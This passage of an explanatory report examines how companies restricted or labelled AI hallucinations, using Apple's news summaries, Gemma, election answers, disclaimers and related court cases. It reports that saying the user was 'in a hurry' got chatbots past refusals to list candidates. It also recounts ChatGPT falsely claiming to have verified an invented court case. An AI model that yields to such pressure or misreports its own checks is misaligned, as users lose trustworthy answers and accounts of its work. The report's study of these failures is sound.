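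The BBC complained that month. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this was not enough. On 16 January, MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported that Apple had then switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software, about a month after the false alert, which Willison (2024) had noted on 14 December.

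More errors had come to light by then. Willison records that a headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that another alert named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before it was played.

These were closed-domain errors. The correct headline was on the phone, so Apple could in principle have checked each summary against it. But Willison understands that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, which would leave little computing power for a second model to check them.

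Apple's block depended on the type of app, so different wording could not get around it. It also removed every accurate news summary. Summaries stayed on for other apps, so the model could still garble a headline that a friend had sent in a message. Apple put these summaries in italics to set them apart from ordinary alerts.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No test could have shown that the risk was zero, because the feature could get any number of test summaries right and still have a small error rate.

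Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025. Users now have to opt in, and a notice warns them that summarising may change a headline's meaning. Apple has not published error rates for the old or new version, so outsiders can't tell whether the summaries became more accurate or Apple simply replaced a restriction with a warning.

### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. Until late 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. On 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025), a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about a criminal allegation that Gemma had invented. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. No such accusation existed, and the campaign took place in 1998.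 Gemma also gave links to supposedly supporting news stories, but they led to error pages and unrelated articles.

Blackburn published the letter on Friday 31 October. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Google announced hours later that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes the announcement and dates it 1 November. In it, Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had "never intended this". Whitwam calls Google vague about its reasons, though the timing suggests that the letter prompted the removal.

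The removal did not affect copies of the model outside Google's control. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes a second letter in which she pointed out that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. Google also still offered Gemma to developers through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

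According to Blackburn, Google had replied that hallucinations are unavoidable in all large language models and that removing the model from AI Studio was enough. She objected that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This shows that Google could avoid this error, but one question is too little evidence to judge Gemini's overall reliability. Google's claim that hallucinations are unavoidable is also too broad, because a finished model can decline to answer.

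Google can change or withdraw Gemini at any time, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models like Gemma.

### Election answers and safeguards outside the model

Gemma's case is an extreme example of a common problem. Companies often put restrictions in the product around a model instead of in the model. They can filter its output, show a banner, or add a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). People who reach the same model through another company's app may get none of these. OpenAI's name filter, for instance, applied to ChatGPT but not to the API.

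France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, but Claude's training data ended in April and did not include the new dates. Anthropic says it changed the system prompt and the election banner to make Claude's cut-off date clearer. Such changes are faster than training a new model, and this is one of the few cases where a company has publicly linked a particular weakness to a particular change.

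For the US midterms of November 2026, Anthropic's chatbot site, Claude.ai, showed a banner that directed users with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service (announcement quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide, *Claude's elections data integration*, 2026). The banner appeared in addition to Claude's answer (Tech Policy Press, *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*), so Claude could still give a wrong date.

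*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a large test of such answers. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

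In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Gardner doesn't give the size of the October sample, so it is hard to know how precise these rates are.

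McQue (2026) covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes Anthropic's response that part of the research used the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

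If that is right, missing safeguards don't explain most of Claude's errors. But the nonprofit did the comparison internally, and comparing the wording of answers would not show the effect of a banner beside them. Testers should use the public website to find out what voters see and the API to find out what the model does without safeguards, and they should report which one they used.

The same dispute arose before the 2024 election. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* describes a test of AI models, run through developer interfaces, in which experts rated half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service for Californians called "Vote by Text". Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, much as Google later said of Gemma. But developers build products for the public, so an error in the model can still reach voters.

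Anthropic ran its own test in the spring of 2026, with more than 600 questions about the midterms. It reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them, and concludes that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. The test measured only whether Claude searched, not whether its answers were right. HalluHard showed that a model with web search can still misreport its sources.

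Supplying official data does not prevent all errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't happening, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to provide trusted election information. OpenAI's partnership covered registration, deadlines and polling places, and the company announced on 20 October that it was live in ChatGPT (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Information on those topics would not have corrected the invented Missouri race.

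Refusals can also give way when a user persists. In McQue's own test, which Bot Mutiny also summarises, five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked. Saying the user was "in a hurry" got around most of these refusals, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini had produced lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test set out to elicit this response and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) supports the point that such requests are rare, reporting them in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week.

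Election questions in general rose from about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude.ai that week to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Less information is usually available about these, so a chatbot is probably also most likely to be wrong about them.

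### When it makes sense to block a whole topic

In 2024 Google had Gemini decline all election questions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer them. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A topic block works like a detector that withholds every answer, so the earlier formula for detectors becomes simpler. If a share e of the answers on the topic is wrong and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, blocking beats answering when:

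L > (1 − e) / e

The table applies this to the October results.

| Voting answers from | Wrong or outdated | Blocking is better if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33% | 2 |
| Copilot | 25% | 3 |
| All seven products | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT | 10% | 9 |

A wrong registration deadline can cost someone their vote, so a penalty above 6 is reasonable. But many of the errors were less serious. If only the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter count as wrong, L has to be above 16 to justify a block. Both thresholds assume that a user who asks about a blocked topic gets nothing. If the chatbot links to the official election website instead, it still helps the user, so a block is justified at a lower penalty.

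The definition of an error matters just as much in other tests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online manipulation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English. But its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) counts 16% as incomplete or unclear and only 12% as inaccurate or outdated, close to Gardner's figure. Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

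Restrictions may also affect some users more than others. Gardner reports that 32% of answers to voting questions asked in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. It isn't clear how many were deliberate blocks, but a developer that tests a restriction only in English could miss such a gap.

### Broad and narrow blocks

The five main cases differ in how much the company restricted and how quickly:

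| Restriction | Who found the errors | Time to act | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, 2024 | users | about a week | other unsupported answers |
| Liver-test queries, 2026 | the Guardian | not disclosed | reworded queries |
| ChatGPT's name filter | probably the people named | not disclosed | the API |
| Apple's news summaries | the BBC and others | about a month | summaries in other apps |
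| Gemma in AI Studio | a US senator | hours after her letter appeared | the API and downloaded copies |

In all five cases, outsiders found the errors after release. Companies' own tests may still be useful, because errors fixed before release rarely become news. The cases also suggest that companies respond faster to publicity than to private complaints. Apple took weeks to answer the BBC's complaint, while Google removed Gemma on the day a senator made her letter public.

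Developers have good reasons to start with a narrow block, which takes effect quickly, is easy to reverse, and leaves most correct answers available. Retraining takes longer and can make a model decline questions on unrelated subjects, as happened in the experiments with abstention training. A company that has just learned of a dangerous answer about liver tests should not leave that answer up for months while it works on a better model.

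If a narrow block is the only response, the model still produces the error for anyone who words the question differently, and journalists who repeat the original query may believe that the company has fixed it. A broader block catches more rewordings but also removes more correct answers. Apple could block by type of app because errors in news were especially harmful and the original alerts remained available, but a chatbot has no equally clear boundary around medical questions.

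These cases are also hard to learn from because companies rarely say which finding led to which restriction. Apple's announcement gave no test results, and Google did not explain the liver-test removals. Bot Mutiny reports that after the election test, Microsoft said only that it had "made improvements" to Copilot's election answers. An outsider who repeats the test and gets a better score can't tell whether Microsoft changed the model, added a filter or improved its search.

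A developer can test a block before relying on it. For the liver-test queries, it could write 100 rewordings that the block should stop and 100 related questions that the system answers well, such as what the liver does. The block is too narrow if 40 of the rewordings get through, and too broad if it stops 30 of the related questions. The developer should run the test on every product that uses the model, in every language the product supports, and repeat it after each update.

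## What warnings say and whether users heed them

A developer can also show a doubtful answer with a warning. The warning can help users choose which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### What triggers a warning

| Warning | Trigger | Information about the answer in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | none, it is always there | none |
| Topic notice | the subject of the question | only how risky the subject is |
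| Hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" | the model's choice of words | some, if the model hedges more when it is wrong |
| Confidence label or percentage | a doubt score | some, if the score is accurate |
| Marked words or passages | a detector or the words' probabilities | some, including where to look |
| Source links | a search or retrieved documents | little until the user opens them |

In 2023, ChatGPT's standing notice read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", as quoted by Willison. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes such notices as ubiquitous on the major platforms. The notices all say that the system can make mistakes and that users should double-check.

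The companies' help pages give more detail, but users see them only if they go looking. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to use ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and to verify quotes and data. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* explains that Claude can display quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and advises against using Claude as the only source.

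OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises users to check important health, legal and financial decisions with a qualified expert. The election banner on Claude.ai also addressed a specific topic, but it was more practical because it linked to a place where voters could check information.

Hedges, confidence figures and marked passages can vary from one answer to the next, so in principle they could point users to the answers that are wrong, but they are often missing when needed. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, warns that Claude can confidently state incorrect information without any signal that the user should verify it.

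### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to add topic notices to many of their health answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often they still did. In early 2025 they asked 17 language models released since 2022 the same 500 common patient questions, repeating each question three times. To count as having a disclaimer, an answer had to state explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor was not enough.

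The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly from its answers on mental health. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers but in only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions. The 2024 average also depends heavily on one model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The low rate in 2025 is more reliable, because none of the four models from that year included disclaimers in more than 2.1% of answers.

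Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers, for questions about X-rays, mammograms and skin photographs, fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, so the plain average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. That is still a large fall, but Gemini was an exception to it.

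The image disclaimers did reflect the stakes to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of mammograms overall and to 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. But a disclaimer doesn't show whether the model has read the mammogram correctly.

Sharma and colleagues used the models through APIs, so their counts exclude any notice an app displays around the answer. They recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. This would remind people that they are not talking to a doctor, which some may forget. But it would not help users tell a correct dose from an incorrect one, because both would come with the disclaimer.

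### Trust, false answers and true answers

A warning can affect how much people trust a system in general, how often they reject its false answers, and how often they reject its true ones. The aim is for users to reject more false answers without rejecting many more true ones, so lower trust is not a benefit in itself.

Suppose that users accept 60% of false answers and 90% of true ones, and that a warning lowers these figures to 50% and 80%. A study that looked only at false answers would call the warning a success. Now apply it to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false:

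| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| False answers accepted | 60 | 50 |
| True answers accepted | 810 | 720 |
| Answers rejected | 130 | 230 |

With the warning, users reject 100 more answers, and ten of those are false. About 7% of the answers they used to accept were false, so rejecting 100 of them at random would have caught about seven. The warning has made users more cautious but barely better at telling true answers from false ones.

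Suppose users reject 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. If they look up each answer elsewhere, they do 100 extra searches to avoid ten errors, which may be worthwhile for drug doses. If they give up on the questions instead, they lose 90 correct answers.

The two acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points both before and after the warning. But some researchers use the ratio of the two rates, which rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and looks like an improvement.

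### Experiments with standing notices

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's, that an answer might contain inaccurate information. They had GPT-3.5 answer general questions truthfully, then write one version of each answer with a subtle fabrication and another with an obvious one. When the true answer was "white", for example, the subtle version described a pale violet hue and the obvious one neon green. Each of 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale. About half the participants saw the warning with every answer.

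With the notice, participants rated 57.4% of obvious fabrications as inaccurate, up from 48.4% without it. For subtle fabrications, the share rose from 25.3% to 31.8%, so participants still missed more than two thirds. The average rating of true answers hardly changed (3.98 without the notice and 4.00 with it). The notice also made participants click "dislike" more often on false answers, but they were no less willing to like or share them.

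This is the best evidence that a standing notice can help people tell true answers from false ones. Since the notice was the same for every answer, the improvement must have come from the participants' own knowledge or from closer reading. That can work when the fabrication is obvious, but it is much less likely to work for a user who has never heard of PGGB, or for a wrong date that looks as plausible as the right one. In addition, two thirds of the answers were false, so the notice was far more apt than it would be on a modern chatbot.

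*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered each question on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third group saw the reasoning without the final answer.

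The table shows how often participants switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Version | False advice followed | True advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 52% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 37% | 58% | 21 points |

The disclaimer did best and was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of the two rates (p = 0.04). But the result comes from only two questions and was one of 12 such comparisons in the study. If no measure had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 39% chance of at least one result this strong.

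The disclaimer did not have the same effect in the jar task. If reliance means moving more than halfway towards the advice, reliance on bad advice fell from 61% to 53% and reliance on good advice fell from 80% to 74%. The two drops were similar in size, much as in the invented example. Bo and colleagues had also asked participants not to use outside help, so nobody could act on the reminder to verify.

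Larger and more recent work suggests that a bare notice does very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to a chat with no label or with one of three banners that stayed above the conversation. The basic banner, which disclosed only that the system was an AI, had no significant effect on any measure of how people saw the system. The other two warned that the system was sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Both reduced trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations.

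That effect is tiny. A randomly chosen person who saw the banner would trust the system less than a randomly chosen person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The banners also had limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice. Sycophancy is a different fault from hallucination, but the gap between people's opinions of the system and their behaviour is a good reason not to judge warnings by trust ratings.

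Some people may trust a system more because of its disclaimer. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of financial, medical and AI-generated content, some participants took disclaimers as signs that the system was honest and aware of its limits. The study had only 52 participants, so it can't show how common this reaction is.

### Hedges in the model's own words

People respond strongly to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

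| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, though large ones are hard to dismiss. People relied on "I would answer" more than on "I'm pretty sure", so an answer that doesn't really express confidence can seem quite confident.

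Hedges help users only if models use them on answers that are likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the models it tested rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When told to state their confidence, they got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. The study also found that people who rate answers for training tend to mark down uncertain ones, so training on those ratings can make models hedge less.

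The probabilities a model assigns to its answers often indicate errors better than the text users see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. The table shows how well the estimates and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as for detectors (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

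| Model and questions | Model's probability | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better judges. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations, typically around 100 words, and 0.57 with only a nine-word statement of how sure the model was.

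The researchers also wrote versions of each explanation with low, medium and high confidence. To simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should, they kept only readers' estimates for versions that matched the model's probability. Readers' estimates became more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

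This is probably because participants had no better answer to replace the doubtful one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues did not let participants look up the short answers, so the study provides little evidence about users who can check.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from an invented AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could check its answers by opening its links or searching the web. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers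 chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

Participants who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. This rose to 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones, though only the first increase was statistically significant. People without the AI got 74.2% right, because the AI was wrong so often. Participants who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's false answers.

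An exploratory analysis separated hedged from unhedged answers within each group:

| Answer | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 48.0% | 89.2% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 52.0% | 83.1% | 31.1 points |

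The first-person hedge reduced acceptance of false answers by 8 points and of true ones by 3. Because the hedges were random, the larger drop for false answers must have come from participants checking. They reported searching the web themselves for 34% of questions with a first-person hedge, up from 23% without one.

People in the first-person group also accepted fewer unhedged false answers than people who never saw a hedge (56% against 67%). Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the hedges making people more cautious in general, even about unhedged answers. This caution had a drawback for the developer, because the group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5 against 3.25).

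### Percentages, marked words and links

People disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks more exact than a hedge. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

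The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong dose, for example, started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a written hint about confidence, or none of these.

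Before people learned whether an answer was right, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.63, so they could hardly tell them apart. The type of indicator explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did, and no other differences in trust were significant. These averages combine high and low confidence, so they don't show how well a low-confidence label works as a warning. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust.

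Marking individual words should be more helpful, since it shows users what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. Participants could open links or search the web.

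| Uncertainty shown | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score per answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 21.5 points |
| Score per reasoning step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 31.3 points |

Shading the words made people accept more of both the true and false answers, though a warning should make them accept fewer false ones. This was possibly because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. None of the three displays improved participants' accuracy, and none significantly changed the difference between acceptance of true and false answers. The paper also gives a lower figure of 47.2% for false answers accepted with no display, which would make all three displays look worse.

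Showing people scores for each reasoning step had another unwanted effect. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, and also searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the diagram of scores instead of checking the facts. This would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but the model produced them itself, and the researchers deliberately kept its typical overconfidence.

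Users have to open source links to check an answer against them. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. The most common fault on HalluHard was citing a real source that did not support the claim, which users can't detect from a title.

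In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources, and one of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was. The figures are self-reported, and the medical experiment suggests they are too high, because participants there claimed to check more often than their clicks showed.

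### Habituation, placement and wording

All of these experiments were short. Bo and colleagues' participants took about ten minutes and Nahar and colleagues' about sixteen, while many people see a chatbot's standing notice every day. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. A model like gpt-5-thinking, which makes a major error in about one answer in 21, would show a standing notice on about 20 answers without a major error for each answer with one. *The Transparency Trap* also reports signs that people overlook standardised disclaimers, as they do web adverts. None of these studies measured how much of a notice's effect remains after a month.

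A developer can slow habituation by warning less often. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, or working them into the conversation so that they are less predictable. Placement probably matters too, because a hedge at the start of an answer is harder to skip than a line at the edge of the screen. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the effect comes from placement.

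A warning's wording can also determine whether users check in the right place. Willison objected to ChatGPT's 2023 notice because the chatbot not only made errors but would also defend them when questioned. It had invented a court case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, then claimed to have double-checked and found it in two legal databases, which it could not access. A user told only to double-check might do so by asking the same chatbot. An instruction such as "Look this case up in Westlaw" would have been much harder to misunderstand.

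Developers can fairly reply that a standing notice takes almost no effort to provide, so even a small benefit justifies it. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues supports them, since the notice helped people spot some false answers without making them doubt the true ones. Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer made people rate the advice as less helpful, but this is a small drawback and there is little reason to remove these notices.

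A general notice does more harm if the developer treats it as a solution. If a company knows that its chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, its users would want to know that too. They can't learn it from a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes", because the same notice would appear if the rate were one in a thousand. Users may also get used to ignoring the notice, and then miss a more important warning that later appears in the same place.

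### What a specific warning needs

A topic notice could include the measured error rate, for example that about one in ten answers on voting deadlines was wrong in the latest test. To measure this rate, the developer needs graded answers to questions that real users ask on the topic. About 400 graded answers would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points.

A developer needs more data to give a confidence percentage, because it has to check that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. Checking this to within five points takes about 250 graded answers in that band, and checking five bands from 50% to 90% takes around 1,500 in total. The developer would need a similar number for each subject or language in which the scores might be more or less reliable.

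For a warning on individual answers, the developer needs to know how often its detector catches errors and how often it raises false alarms. Take the earlier detector, which catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. Suppose the chatbot now shows the flagged answers with a warning instead of withholding them. The share of answers that are wrong would be:

| Error rate overall | With a warning | Without a warning |
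|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 0.3% |

The warning "this answer may well be wrong" is fair in the first case but misleading in the second, where 93% of the flagged answers are right. The warning is still informative there, because a flagged answer is about 20 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but its wording has to change when the model improves.

Current detectors raise many false alarms, though better ones would reduce them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers. It estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard over half of its correct answers to cut that rate to 5%. If the developer showed the discarded answers with a warning instead, at least three in five warnings would be on correct answers.

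The developer also has to test the warning on people, with both true and false answers. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance but cautions that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their actual users. These tests need to be larger than most have been so far. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of false answers from 60% to 50% and leaves acceptance of true ones at 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that users have become better at telling true answers from false ones, a tester needs about 530 judgements of each kind of answer with the warning, and the same number without it. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 of each, and several came from the same person, so their study could easily have missed a useful effect.

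## Whether a warning satisfies regulators and courts

A warning that does little for users can still protect the developer. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because the user had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. A year later a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews. The court rejected Google's defence that users know they need to check such answers.

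### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link, but after several more attempts it produced a summary with an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

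The judge decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent reasons: the answer did not communicate facts, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not recover any damages.

The warnings mattered most for the first reason. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide to such cases, lists the circumstances she relied on:

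- ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data.
- OpenAI had repeatedly warned, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information".
- Riehl had a copy of the actual complaint and could compare the two.
- He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, and he soon realised that it had done so here.

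Only the second of these is a standing notice. The messages about the link and the training data were much more informative, because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular answer. The judgment therefore gives weak support to a company whose only warning is a line at the bottom of the screen.

Walters argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users naturally take its answers as factual, and a jury should at least consider the question (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). This didn't help him, because Riehl had not believed the answer. The argument would be stronger for someone whose customers or neighbours had believed it. Quinn Emanuel also doubts that courts will let disclaimers defeat most claims while companies market their products as accurate research assistants.

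The court treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The court found that he had not even shown negligence, the lower standard that usually applies to private individuals. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been.

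OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors also counted in its favour. Its expert called them "industry-leading", and Walters offered no contrary evidence. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it. Goldman also warns against reading much into such a weak case. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages, so OpenAI would have won even if ChatGPT had shown no warnings.

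### The Munich judgment

The Munich case concerned a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the name. The overview included a claim that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, along with advice on what readers could do about it. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

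The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

In its judgment of 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, identifies three grounds:

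1. The overviews answered the question in their own words and with their own structure, instead of just listing links.
2. They made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, such as a connection between the publishers and other companies accused of subscription scams.
3. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites over those claims, because the websites had never made them. If Google were not responsible either, the publishers might have had no one to sue.

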